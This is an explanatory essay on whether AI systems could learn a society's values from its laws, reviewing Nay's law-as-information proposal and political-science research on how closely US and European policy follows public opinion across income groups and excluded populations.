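# Whose Values Count When an AI Learns from Democratic Policy

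## What would it mean for an AI to learn a society's values from its laws?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in ways that people endorse. It involves choosing a standard for a system's behavior and solving the technical problem of getting the system to keep to it. Choosing the standard is hard because the people whom the system affects disagree about a great deal. Some legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed that the standard should come from law. Democracies have long experience of turning what their citizens want into statutes, regulations and court decisions. Together, these texts form a legal record that people can learn from and that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can train on.

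The proposal depends on a link between a society's laws and what its citizens think, which makes it important to distinguish preferences from values. A preference is a person's ranking of possible outcomes or policies, such as ranking a lower speed limit above a higher one. A value is the more general standard the person would give as the reason, perhaps that a child's safety matters more than a driver's time. Laws are much closer in form to preferences than to values. A speed limit is a number, and anyone reading it has to infer why people chose it.

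### Why designers need a source of values

An engineer who trains a system by reward needs a value V(*s*, *a*) for each situation *s* and action *a*. The value should be high when people would want the system to take that action in that situation, and low when they would not. This is manageable in a board game, where the values can be based on winning, but nobody can specify them all for an assistant that books travel, answers medical questions and moves money.

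*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) points out that the reward function never contains everything people care about, and that training covers only a sparse sample of the situations the system will meet later. Nay's later restatement of the same case, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of the damage an incomplete reward can do. Suppose an outcome has *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them. A system that optimises the objective will often push the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, since nothing in the objective penalises extremes. If people cared about one of those variables, they get a terrible result even though the system did exactly what its objective specified.

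Chatbot developers deal with the problem mainly through preference training. People compare a model's answers, and developers usually train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. No one has to write down V(*s*, *a*), but this method raises the question of whose comparisons developers collect, and companies still write the guidelines that define a good answer.

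### From policy data to a legal agenda

In a paper on preference training, OpenAI researchers left open the question of how to design a process that represents the people the technology affects and combines their values in a way many groups could accept. Nay and Daily (2022) replied in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy* that democratic policy-making already attempts this, continuously and, ideally, in the open. In their view, a model could learn the missing rewards from policy, because every rule, standard and precedent records a judgement about what people may do in some kind of situation.

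Nay and Daily estimate that the US federal government alone produces around a million pages of bills and regulations a year, which gives an AI plenty to learn from and is far too much for anyone to encode by hand. They say a model has "comprehension" if it performs well on new examples of the task it trained on, and "understanding" if it can carry what it learned over to different tasks with little further training. For example, a model that has seen only privacy law from before the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, would show understanding if it could read the regulation and a company's privacy policy and judge whether the policy complies. They claim only comprehension for their own system, which predicts how bills will affect listed companies. Passing even the test of understanding would show legal skill, but it would not show that a model can work out what Europeans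 value about privacy, or act on those values where no regulation applies.

In the 2023 article, Nay turned the suggestion into a research agenda. His main addition was to split alignment into two problems, aligning an AI with its user and aligning it with society. The first resembles writing a contract. The parties cannot foresee every contingency, so lawyers fill the gaps with standards such as "reasonable" and, in some relationships, with fiduciary duty, the loyalty and care that a trustee or investment adviser owes a client. Nay thinks that an AI could learn from such cases how to fill the gaps in a user's instructions. But a system that serves one person faithfully may harm everyone else, and he expects that success with individual users would, other things equal, make the wider world less safe. Public law is supposed to address the second problem by teaching the AI what it should not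 do to third parties while it pursues its user's ends.

Nay's case for public law is mostly a case against its rivals. One rival is the moral judgement of ordinary people, which researchers collect by asking them to label situations as right or wrong. He grants that models already predict such labels reasonably well. His complaint is that the labels have no authority, go out of date almost at once and come with no agreed way of checking them. The other rival is ethical theory, and here he gives six reasons:

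1. No ethical theory is precise enough to build from.
2. No theory has faced rigorous tests outside universities, so developers have few real applications to train on.
3. Philosophers lack settled precedent, even within a single school.
4. If developers did agree on a theory, they would have no means of bringing everyone else round to it.
5. They would also have no accepted procedure for revising it as moral opinion changed.
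6. Companies want to limit their liability, and so will more readily deploy a system that obeys the law than one that pursues a moral ideal at some cost in performance.

He argues that law does better on each count. Courts settle what a rule requires by applying its general words to particular facts, and they leave a written record of the result. People widely accept the government's authority to impose that result. Legislatures also amend statutes, so a model that tracked current law would update whenever the law did.

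Most of these are qualities of a good authority, and an authority could have nearly all of them while representing people badly. A court's ruling that a landlord acted lawfully cannot confirm that housing law matches what landlords and tenants value. Only the fifth of the six reasons, about revision, bears on whether law tracks values, and it helps only if legislatures amend the law when opinion changes. To connect law with opinion, Nay needs a further argument, which he takes from the legal scholar Richard McAdams.

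### Legislation as a weighted poll

In *The Expressive Powers of Law*, as quoted by Nay, McAdams argues that elected legislators gain by passing laws that match "actual attitudes (and actual future votes)". They risk their jobs if they defy public opinion or misjudge it, so they have good reason to find out what voters think and which polls to trust. Someone who later reads the statute benefits from that work. McAdams calls legislation "a handy aggregation of the polling data on which the legislators relied", weighted by their expert view of each poll's reliability.

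Suppose that *m* polls report levels of support p₁, …, pₘ for a bill, and that a legislator gives them weights w₁, …, wₘ, which add up to one, according to how much the legislator trusts each poll. The legislator estimates support as w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ and votes for the bill if the estimate clears the level that keeps the seat safe. A reader who sees only the enacted law can infer that enough legislators' estimates cleared that level, but not by how much.

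Nay argues that legislation is a better source on citizens' attitudes than polls, which cover mainstream issues, are not available for local ones, and give answers that shift with wording and sampling. He considers legislation fuller and more trustworthy because the people who made it had something to lose. He admits that special interests can influence legislatures, but holds that legislation still largely reflects what citizens believe. In his examples, a ban on employment discrimination against LGBT workers may reflect a widespread attitude against the practice, the Endangered Species Act reflects a certain view of how people should relate to nature, and a ban on using a phone while driving reflects a belief that doing so causes accidents.

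The argument is a good one, but it covers less than the proposal does. It depends on politicians' fear of losing an election, so it applies directly to elected legislators and the statutes they pass. But much of the legal record consists of regulations written by agency officials and federal case law produced by appointed judges. McAdams's parenthesis about future votes also limits the argument, because a politician who wants to keep a seat attends to the people who will vote and the issues they will vote on, and "citizens' attitudes" covers much more than that.

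Political scientists use two measures to test whether legislators follow public opinion. Congruence is agreement between a policy in force and what most people, or most of a group, want. Responsiveness is how much more likely a policy is to change, or to take a certain form, when more people want that. McAdams's argument is a reason to expect responsiveness, since legislators who fear losing their seats should move as opinion moves. It is a much weaker reason to expect congruence, because legislators who left office long ago wrote many of the statutes still in force.

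Nay concedes in his abstract that law is "partly a reflection of historically contingent political power" and so combines citizens' preferences imperfectly. Nay and Daily had already said in a footnote that policy leaves out many important values, and that democratic policy-making has faults but may still be the best approach available. The 2023 claim is also comparative: law, "if properly parsed", is the most legitimate source a computer could learn from.

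Nay uses the term "expressive power" for how much a given law tells us about what citizens now value, and he wants future methods to weight laws by it. Recent statutes would presumably count for more than old ones. A rule about which side of the road to drive on would count for almost nothing, since it coordinates traffic and expresses no value. He also wants the weighting to reflect whether a law expresses the views of historically marginalised groups, and the restatement adds that past injustice can keep some areas of law from updating fast enough to express what people think today. Both works leave the method as an open research problem. The problem is hard because a researcher needs some measure of citizens' values from outside the law to find out which laws track them, and the obvious candidate is the opinion poll, which the proposal ranked below legislation.

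### Constraint, evidence and settlement

Discussions of AI and law tend not to distinguish between three things one might do with a law. The ban on phoning while driving shows how they differ.

An AI system can treat the ban on texting while driving as a constraint, so that it doesn't show a text conversation to someone who is driving. To do this, the system needs information about what the law requires and when it applies, but not about what the public thinks of the ban.

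A system can also treat the ban as evidence. It infers that legislators thought phones dangerous enough to prohibit and that the public will give up some convenience for fewer crashes. It then applies this to cases the statute doesn't mention, such as how much to distract a person using a power saw. The inference about the public is sound only if that attitude led to the ban. If the ban passed because a manufacturer of hands-free kits lobbied for it, the system has learned something false about the public.

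Finally, a system can treat the ban as a legitimate settlement of a disagreement. Some drivers think the rule is foolish, but they still have reason to accept it because a legislature with the authority to decide heard both sides first. A law used this way has to come from a procedure that the losing side can recognise as fair, but it does not have to match what most people want.

The uses come apart in both directions. A rule about driving on the right is a firm constraint and a perfectly good settlement, and it contains no evidence about values. A statute that passes by two votes after a bitter campaign may settle a question for a generation while showing mainly that the country was split. So a defect that spoils law for one purpose can leave it serviceable for another. If wealthy donors shape tax law, the tax code becomes poor evidence of what the public values, and the fairness of the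 settlement comes into doubt as well, but an AI that prepares tax returns should still fill them in lawfully. (Laws so unjust that obeying them is itself a wrong are a separate matter.)

The reasons for the proposal support different uses of law. Court rulings, precedent and accepted authority are reasons to treat law as a settlement, and fear of liability is a reason to treat it as a constraint. The claim that AI could learn a society's *values* from law requires treating law as evidence of those values, and the case for doing so depends almost entirely on McAdams's argument and on how faithfully legislatures revise the law.

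### Law as a lower bound

Researchers who have since built a field around these ideas make a more modest claim. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by seventeen researchers in law, computer science and philosophy, defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. It distinguishes legal alignment, which concerns how the system itself behaves, from the regulation of AI, which places duties on the companies and people who build and use the systems.

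They describe three pathways. Designers can use the content of legal rules as a target, so that a system marketing a product makes no fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law formally binds an AI. Designers can also borrow methods of interpretation, such as the canons judges use to read ambiguous statutes, and have a system apply them to the vague principles in its guidelines. Or they can copy legal structures, such as the law of agency, which sets out when an employee must go back to the employer for clarification.

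In the survey's terms, this is a "lower bound". A system that breaks the law has failed, but one that obeys it may still behave badly, so other approaches are needed too. Nay, by contrast, wanted law to be the core framework and ethics a secondary effort. Kolt and colleagues also argue on different grounds from Nay, deriving the advantages of law primarily from its public legitimacy. Legislatures and courts work under rules that a political community recognises, give reasons, and answer to the public in ways that a company drafting its own guidelines does not. This argument supports law as constraint and as settlement without requiring statutes to measure public opinion as polls do. It does require the institutions to work reasonably well, and the survey repeatedly qualifies its claims accordingly ("ideally", "when operating properly", "at least in principle").

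Some developers already use law as something like a minimum standard. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification requires its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's original "constitution" for its Claude models went a little further and borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, though the revised version dropped them. Even when law is only a minimum standard, someone has to choose whether a system follows the law of the place where its servers are, where its developer or user lives, or where the people it affects live.

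### Objections to learning values from law

The most obvious objection is that law expresses only part of what people value. Most lies and most unkindness are legal, but that doesn't mean people are indifferent to them. Novels, religious teaching and ordinary conduct contain evidence on such matters, and a capable model can draw on them as well as the law. Nay accepts that the law is silent on many important values, and writes that a user might choose an ethical framework for the AI to fill the gaps. The restatement adds that public law mostly consists of prohibitions, so it is unclear how far it can guide an AI towards goals worth pursuing. Nay's defence of using law is that no other source has been through an authoritative process for combining what people want. That is a strong reason to turn to law when people disagree and someone has to decide, but a weak reason to think that law holds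 better information about people than everything else they have written and done.

Another objection is that the merits defenders see in democratic lawmaking belong to the process when it works well, whereas a developer has to train on the statutes that exist. Those include laws that few people would now defend and laws that contradict each other across a state border, as American abortion laws do. Defenders can again reply that actual law should be compared with actual alternatives, such as a company's in-house ethics, and that a citizen who dislikes a law can at least complain to an elected representative. This reply is fair, and it shows that law deserves a place among the sources. But being better than what a company would write is not enough to make law a record of a society's values.

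A different worry is that the proposal solves the easier half of the problem. Any very capable system will understand the law, and the danger is that it will not follow it. Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is specifying the right objective, from inner alignment, which is getting a system to pursue that objective rather than another one it picked up in training. Nay draws the same distinction and likens inner alignment to a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. Learning from law is mainly a proposal about outer alignment, so the worry is correct. But it applies equally to every other proposal about what an AI's values should be, and researchers who solved inner alignment would still need to decide what objective to give the system.

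Nay adds the condition that human institutions must continue to make legislation, regulation and precedent, so that the law expresses human views. Otherwise, using law as evidence of a society's values would become circular, because models trained on the legal record would partly be learning from the output of earlier models.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which Nay quotes, describes three decisions that anyone who wants an AI to reflect many people's views has to make. The first is standing, or whose views to include; a person has standing if their preferences count. The second is measurement, or how to find out what those views are. The third is aggregation, or how to combine them into the single view that guides the AI. An aggregation rule is a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one ranking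 or choice. Baum warns that each decision poses difficult ethical dilemmas and that some options lead to catastrophic results.

Preference training involves all three decisions, usually made informally. A company gives standing to the people it pays or invites to compare answers. It measures their preferences through those comparisons and aggregates them by fitting one reward model to all the comparisons. Nay advises taking inspiration from democracy and law instead of reinventing such procedures "in ivory towers and corporate bubbles."

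A developer who follows this advice lets a legislature decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to aggregate them. Election law determines who can vote. Elections, hearings, lobbying and the legislators' own reading of the polls measure people's values, and votes in committees and chambers aggregate them. The developer inherits all of these choices, including the bad ones, and then has to make the same three decisions again: which countries' laws to include, how to infer a value from a text, and how much weight to give each law. A model that learned its values from American law and was used in Nigeria would give Nigerians no standing, however well Congress represented Americans. Nay acknowledges that his work so far deals with US law and would have to extend to other legal systems.

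## Does policy follow the public, and which part of the public?

Anyone who treats statutes as evidence of public values assumes that legislatures tend to enact what people want. Political scientists have tested this for decades, mostly in the United States, by comparing opinion polls with the policies governments later adopted. They broadly agree that policy moves with public opinion, but they disagree about how often it matches what the majority wants, and much more about whose opinion it moves with.

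### Congruence and responsiveness

Matsusaka (2025) defines congruence as f(Y − W), where Y is how a legislator acted, W is how the constituents wanted the legislator to act, and f is any function that peaks when the two are equal and falls as they move apart, such as −|Y − W|. He measures responsiveness by fitting a line across many legislators, Y = α + βW + e, where e is everything else that affects their actions. The slope β is the responsiveness, or how much Y rises when W rises by one unit. Other researchers apply the same two measures to whole states, with the policy in force as Y.

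Suppose the typical residents of five states want sales taxes of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 per cent, and every legislature sets the rate two points higher. Responsiveness is perfect (β = 1), but no state has the rate its residents want, and the excess appears in α. Conversely, if a federal court imposes one rule on every state, and most people in each state happen to like it, congruence is complete but responsiveness is zero.

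Many policies have only two settings. For example, a state either permits the death penalty or does not. Suppose support for a new law in ten states stands at 42, 46, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 62, 68 and 72 per cent, and legislators act only when support passes 65. Policy is responsive, because the two states with the strongest support have the law. But it is congruent in only four states, the two that adopted the law and the two where most people oppose it. In the other six, the majority wants a law it does not have.

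A model that took each enacted law in this example as a sign of majority support would be right both times. If it also took the absence of a law as a sign of majority opposition, it would be wrong in six of eight states.

### Opinion and policy in the US states

A national poll of 1,500 people includes two or three from Wyoming, far too few to estimate what Wyoming thinks. Researchers get round this with a technique called multilevel regression and poststratification. They first use all the respondents to model how opinion varies with characteristics such as age, sex, race and education, and with the state where a person lives. Where a state has few respondents, the model relies mostly on similar people elsewhere. They then use the census to count how many people of each type live in the state, and average the model's predictions in those proportions:

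state opinion = Σ(N × π) / ΣN

Here N is the number of people of a given type in the state, π is the model's predicted share of them who support the policy, and the sums run over all the types. If 40% of a state's adults are under 45, and the model predicts 70% support among them and 50% among those 45 and over, the estimate for the state is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58%.

The method is least accurate in a state whose people think differently from similar people elsewhere, because the model pulls that state's estimate towards those of other states. An error of a few points hardly affects a slope across fifty states, but it can turn a 48% minority into a 51% majority and so reverse a finding on congruence.

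Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, used national surveys to estimate state opinion on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. Policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific issue, even after they controlled for other influences, but it matched the majority only half the time.

Matsusaka (2010) compared majority opinion with policy on ten prominent issues in all fifty states and found a match 59% of the time. In the *Journal of Politics*, Matsusaka (2025) cites five studies, including his own, as evidence that specific policies match the majority only about half the time. A legislature that tossed a coin on every yes-or-no question would do as well. Unlike coin tosses, though, these legislatures' decisions respond to public opinion. The two findings can both be true if states behave somewhat like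 the ten in the example, where more support makes a law more likely but legislators act at the wrong level of support.

Later work fits that reading. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms the deficit with newer data but finds some improvement on seven prominent questions of health and immigration policy. States were more likely to change a policy to match public opinion when the majority was larger. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2017) studied the states from 1936 to 2014 and found their responsiveness over time mostly reassuring.

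This is roughly what we would expect from McAdams's argument about legislators who fear for their seats. It is also of some use to a developer, because if one state has a law and another doesn't, that is fair evidence that support is higher in the first. It is much harder to tell from the statutes whether a majority in either state wants the law. A model would therefore learn more about public opinion by comparing jurisdictions than by treating any one statute as a sign of what the majority wants.

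### How opinion reacts to policy

Opinion also changes in response to policy, which complicates any comparison between the two. In *The Public as Thermostat*, Wlezien (1995) studied a survey question that had asked Americans almost every year since 1973 whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on defence, health, education and other areas. He measured net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little".

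An answer to this question depends on two things, the level of spending people want (W) and the level they have (P). In his model the demand for more is R = W − P, so from one year to the next

ΔR = ΔW − ΔP.

If the public behaves like this, it works like a thermostat. It asks for more spending when spending is below the level it wants, and this demand fades as spending catches up. No survey measures that level, W, directly, so Wlezien used stand-ins. For defence he used the public's dislike of the Soviet Union, and for social programmes its expectations about the economy.

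Wlezien found that from 1977 to 1991, a 1% real increase in defence appropriations reduced net support for more defence spending by about 2.7 points. The sample has only fifteen annual observations, but the estimate barely changed when he dropped the two years of fastest growth under Reagan. The reaction to social spending was far weaker. People did not reliably respond to the budget of a particular programme, with welfare as a partial exception, but they did respond to the total for five social programmes, by about 0.18 points for each 1%. Wlezien's explanation is that news about individual social budgets reaches few people.

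So a fall in the demand for more of something need not mean that people have stopped valuing it. Suppose the public wants 100 units of defence and has 80, so it asks for 20 more. If the government provides 15, the demand for more drops to 5, although the public still wants 100. A model that learned from polls and budgets without accounting for this thermostat effect could infer that the public had turned against defence just after the government gave it most of what it wanted. Representation also depends on the public reacting to policy in this way. *Degrees of Democracy*, a later book on the same theory, argues that without such a reaction, the preferences recorded in polls would be of little use even to politicians who wanted to follow them.

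The thermostat model does not fit every issue. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, found that public opinion on many issues responds to which party governs, while opinion on a small but important class of issues follows cultural shifts instead. This second class is probably where W changes most and where an old statute is the worst guide to what people now think.

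### A thousand questions

The discussion so far has treated "the public" as a single body with a single majority. When the public contains groups that disagree, both measures can look good even though policy favours one group.

Suppose a hypothetical country has a richer and a poorer group, and both have views on 1,000 policy questions. The groups agree on 900, and policy follows them on 585 of those. On the 100 where they disagree, policy follows the richer group 60 times and the poorer group 40 times. The richer group therefore gets its way on 645 questions (64.5%) and the poorer group on 625 (62.5%). The overall gap is only two points because the groups agree on most questions, even though policy favors the richer group 60 to 40 when they disagree.

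Even if the richer group won all 100 disputes, the overall success rates would be 68.5% and 58.5%. These rates can never differ by more than the share of questions in dispute, so they are a poor test of equal treatment. Similarly, a model that learns values from policy could have high overall agreement with both groups and still match the richer group's views whenever the two conflict. A developer would have to test it on the disputed questions separately.

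### Gilens's data on income and policy

The largest attempt to test whether actual policy follows public opinion is by the political scientist Martin Gilens. He and his assistants collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. They then checked news reports and government records to see whether the change happened within four years. Of the 1,923 questions, 1,779 had a clear outcome and answers broken down by income.

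Different surveys use different income brackets, so Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, fitted a curve to each question that predicted support from income and income squared. He then estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, which represent the poor, the middle and the affluent. On 451 questions with identical brackets, the estimates differed from the actual answers by about two percentage points on average, with a correlation of 0.99.

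Across all the questions, a proposal was more likely to pass when any of the three groups supported it more. The slope was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. But the groups mostly wanted the same things. The correlation between the preferences of the affluent and the middle was 0.94, so a government that responded only to the affluent would have appeared to respond to the middle too. Gilens therefore looked separately at the questions on which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. On those questions, policy still followed the preferences of the affluent but had almost no relation to those of the poor or the middle.

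In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page put the preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans into one statistical model, along with an index of how many powerful interest groups favoured or opposed each proposal. They corrected for survey error that the two income groups share, which lowered the correlation between the groups' preferences to 0.78. The coefficients show how strongly each predictor is associated with a proposal's adoption, first by itself and then with the other two held constant.

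| Predictor | By itself | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| The middle (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With the other two held constant, the chance of adoption was around 30% whether few or many people in the middle liked a proposal. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five. Journalists called the United States an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their finding. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that they often get what they want only because the affluent want it too.

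In this research, "affluent" means at the 90th percentile of household income. That was just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in California earn together. Gilens and Page used this group as a stand-in for multimillionaires, who they suspected had the real influence but whose views they could not measure.

### The dispute over the middle class

The near-zero coefficient for the middle is the weakest part of the result. Bashir (2015) pointed out that regression has trouble separating two predictors that move together this closely, especially when the outcome is yes or no. To test the method, he generated artificial predictors with the same correlations as the real ones, chose the true coefficients himself, and checked whether the regression recovered them. When he gave the middle a true coefficient of 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the regression estimated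 it as essentially zero in over 20% of trials. The problem went away when the predictors were less closely related.

The published estimate is still a reasonable guess after Bashir's simulation. By his figures, a true value of 0.41 is only about 40% as likely as a true value of 0.03 to produce the published result. But that difference is too small to conclude that half the country has no influence. The model's three predictors also account for only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. Even when neither income group favoured a change, it went through 23% of the time.

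Bashir then counted the cases in which the majority of the middle and the majority of the affluent disagreed. There were 185, and the middle got its way in 47% of them. With that many cases, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the result is indistinguishable from an even split. The true margin is wider because the cases overlap. At least nine of the survey questions concerned NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and each appears in the data as a separate win for the affluent.

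This count can overstate the middle's influence. Bashir notes that the middle preferred the status quo more often than the affluent did when they disagreed, and two-thirds of all proposals failed. A group that tends to oppose change will often win in such a system even if the government ignores it. Suppose the middle opposed change in 60% of the disputes, and the government ignored both groups and passed a third of proposals. The middle would then win about 53% of the time. Against that baseline, the middle's 47% would suggest a slight tilt towards the affluent, much smaller than in the popular version of the finding, in which the rich nearly always win.

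Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), made a different objection, that two groups can differ in how much they support every proposal and still rank the proposals in the same order. Say 75% of the affluent and 60% of the middle favour one bill, while 45% and 30% favour another. The groups differ by 15 points on both bills, but a government that followed either group would pass the first and drop the second. Enns found that even on issues with such gaps, policy ended up about where it would if officials had represented the middle and ignored the affluent.

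In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens reported that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison used 5.1% of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different, or 1.1% of the total. That is a good answer to the claim that most policy ignores the middle, but a weaker one to the claim that the inequality matters, because a count treats all proposals as equally important. The groups disagree about taxes, trade and corporate regulation, where a few decisions can affect everyone for decades.

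Both sides had so far accepted that the questions with a preference gap were the ones to study. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, now argues that selecting those questions produced the famous result through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. An invented example with four kinds of proposal shows how this can happen.

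| Kind of proposal | Support among affluent | Support among poor | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| D | 50% | 70% | 30% |

The affluent support A and B more than the poor do, and the reverse is true of C and D. Within each pair, 20 points more support goes with 10 points more adoption for both groups. When all four are combined, adoption rises from 20% to 30% to 40% as support among the affluent rises from 30% to 50% to 70%. It stays at 30% as support among the poor rises over the same range, so the poor seem to have no effect.

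Enns finds the same conditions in Gilens's data. Selecting proposals that the affluent and the poor support to different degrees tends to pick ones with high support within the group that likes them more. It also tends to pick ones with low support within the group that likes them less. The affluent were more often the group that liked a proposal more, and the proposals they liked more than the poor did passed more often.

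The affluent could still dominate policy in this example. Officials who listened only to the affluent would produce these four adoption rates. So would officials who listened only to the poor, if proposals like A and B passed 20 points more often for some unrelated reason, such as support from business. No analysis of the table alone can distinguish these two cases. Enns thinks Gilens's data cannot settle whether government responds more to one income group than another, and his simulations show that failing to find unequal responsiveness does not prove that responsiveness is equal. He does claim that policy change follows the opinion of the public as a whole, even after he accounts for organised business and mass-membership groups.

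Studies with other data have mostly found less inequality than Gilens did. Enns lists Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) among several teams that found similar responsiveness to different income groups. He also cites Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013). Instead of using polls, they compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with votes on the same proposals in the richest and poorest neighbourhoods, and did not find that lower income meant less representation. Other studies have found differences that depend on the state, the policy or the party in power. The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence now looks too strong, but the milder claim that policy tends to favour the better-off when income groups disagree is still plausible, though hard to prove.

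### Germany, the Netherlands and Norway

Private money plays a smaller part in European elections, so researchers can use Europe to test whether donations explain the American pattern. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2017) for Germany, Schakel (2021) for the Netherlands and Mathisen (2022) for Norway used Gilens's method of comparing survey answers from people at different incomes with what the government later did. All three studies reported that policy responded more to the better-off. If they are right, campaign donations cannot be the only cause, and researchers have to consider others, such as who becomes a legislator and who votes.

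But studies that copy the design also copy its problems. Enns lists the Dutch and Norwegian studies among those that analyse preference gaps, and he intends his recommendations for cross-national research as well as for the United States. Agreement between four countries supports the finding much less than it would if each study had its own method, because a single flaw could have produced the same result in all of them.

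Comparing only the affluent with the poor can also mislead because it leaves out everyone in between. Suppose a government follows the middle, as a party trying to win a majority would, and the middle agrees with the affluent more often than with the poor. The affluent will then look better represented than the poor, even though the government gave them no special attention. Policy sometimes corresponds most closely to the middle or even the bottom of the income scale in a group of studies that includes some of the European and comparative work Enns cites, such as Elkjær and Iversen (2020).

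### What the comparison with polls leaves out

Most of the argument over Gilens is about influence, but these studies show only that opinion and policy are correlated. Officials may be following public opinion, shaping it, or reacting to the same events as everyone else. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to use the law for.

Law can often serve as evidence of people's values even if they did not influence it. In Gilens's data, middle-income and affluent people were on the same side on about nine in ten questions. If officials listened only to the affluent, their decisions would still tell a model something about middle-income people's views on those questions. The inference would fail on the remaining tenth, and a model could not tell from the statutes which questions those were. When law is treated as a settlement, however, influence is essential, because people on the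 losing side have much less reason to accept a law if the legislature never heard them.

The studies also cover a small and unusual part of the law, because pollsters ask about what is in the news. Lax and Phillips found that policy is more likely to match opinion on prominent issues, so law probably represents people best on the questions with good polling. Nay and Daily want a model to learn from bills and regulations, most of which concern matters that pollsters have never asked about and most people have no view on. Polls about existing proposals also reveal little about the proposals that lobbying and procedure kept off the agenda, and election returns leave out people without a vote.

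A gap between rich and poor in a poll may reflect what they know as well as what they value. Bashir mentions foreign aid, which people on middle incomes often oppose much more than the affluent do. Most Americans greatly overestimate aid's share of the federal budget. Someone who opposes aid because they think it costs a quarter of the budget may care about poor foreigners as much as someone who supports it. Similarly, Wlezien found that better-educated people reacted more to changes in social spending, presumably because they were more likely to hear about them. A model that inferred values from such poll answers would mistake a difference in information for a difference in concern. A policy that went against the poll might be closer to what people would want if they knew the figures.

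### Public opinion on AI regulation

Policy and public opinion may now have diverged on the regulation of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

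People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation. In some pairs both proposals had the same aim, which dilutes the difference, so people must have picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time when the aims differed. People also slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these two features mattered about a quarter as much. Safety came first in every country, although in China the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

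Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that regulation is systematically out of line with what citizens want. They judge the European Union's approach the closest fit and the American approach the worst. American policy emphasises innovation, leadership by the market and national freedom of action, but American respondents preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, so the mismatch concerns only the first two features.

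This doesn't establish a failure of congruence, because the opinions and policies aren't about the same thing. The opinions are about imaginary proposals, while the policies are the researchers' summaries of each country's general approach. People also rated the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so many of those who chose safety would accept a rule that promoted innovation. The wording was about *strengthening* safety, so the answers depend on how much protection people think they have now. If the United States passed strict safety rules, Wlezien's thermostat model would predict a fall in demand for more.

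Lundgren and Tallberg's survey also compared "elite" respondents, who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. The elite group cared less about putting safety before innovation, which is closer to American policy. But it also more strongly favored having governments write the rules instead of firms, and American policy does less of that. So if American AI policy does diverge from what the public wants, it is not simply following educated, well-paid professionals instead.

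## Whose preferences are missing from the law?

The dispute over income and influence is about how much weight legislators give to adults, most of whom can vote. Other people are subject to the same laws, or affected by them, but have no vote. Their exclusion raises the question of standing, one of the three decisions Baum describes, and changes what anyone can learn from a law.

Suppose a legislature sets the budget for clinics at a weighted average of what two groups want, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The first group wants to spend 100 million and the second wants 200 million, so the budget is 110 million. Someone who knows the budget, the weights and what the first group wants can work out what the second group wants: (110 − 0.9 × 100) / 0.1 = 200. If the second group has no standing, its weight is zero and the budget is 100 million whatever it wants, so nobody can infer its preference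 from the budget. Nobody knows real weights this exactly, but the law may at least reflect some of what voters with little influence want.

### Who has no vote

Children make up more than a fifth of the US population. Many laws concern them, because parents and other adults vote with children in mind, but these laws reflect what adults want for children. That may be enough for a two-year-old, but a sixteen-year-old can disagree with adults about school attendance and curfews, and a model that learned from laws on these subjects would learn only the adults' views.

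Non-citizens who live in the United States pay taxes and must obey its laws, but cannot vote in national elections. Residents of Puerto Rico are U.S. citizens but elect no voting member of Congress. Voting rights for people with criminal convictions vary by state. Maine and Vermont let prisoners vote, while some states bar certain people long after their release. Criminal law therefore leaves out the preferences of many of the people who know most about the effects of prison.

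People abroad have no vote on another country's tariffs or emissions, and people not yet born cannot vote at all. A law still in force may also date from a time when most of the adults it governed could not vote.

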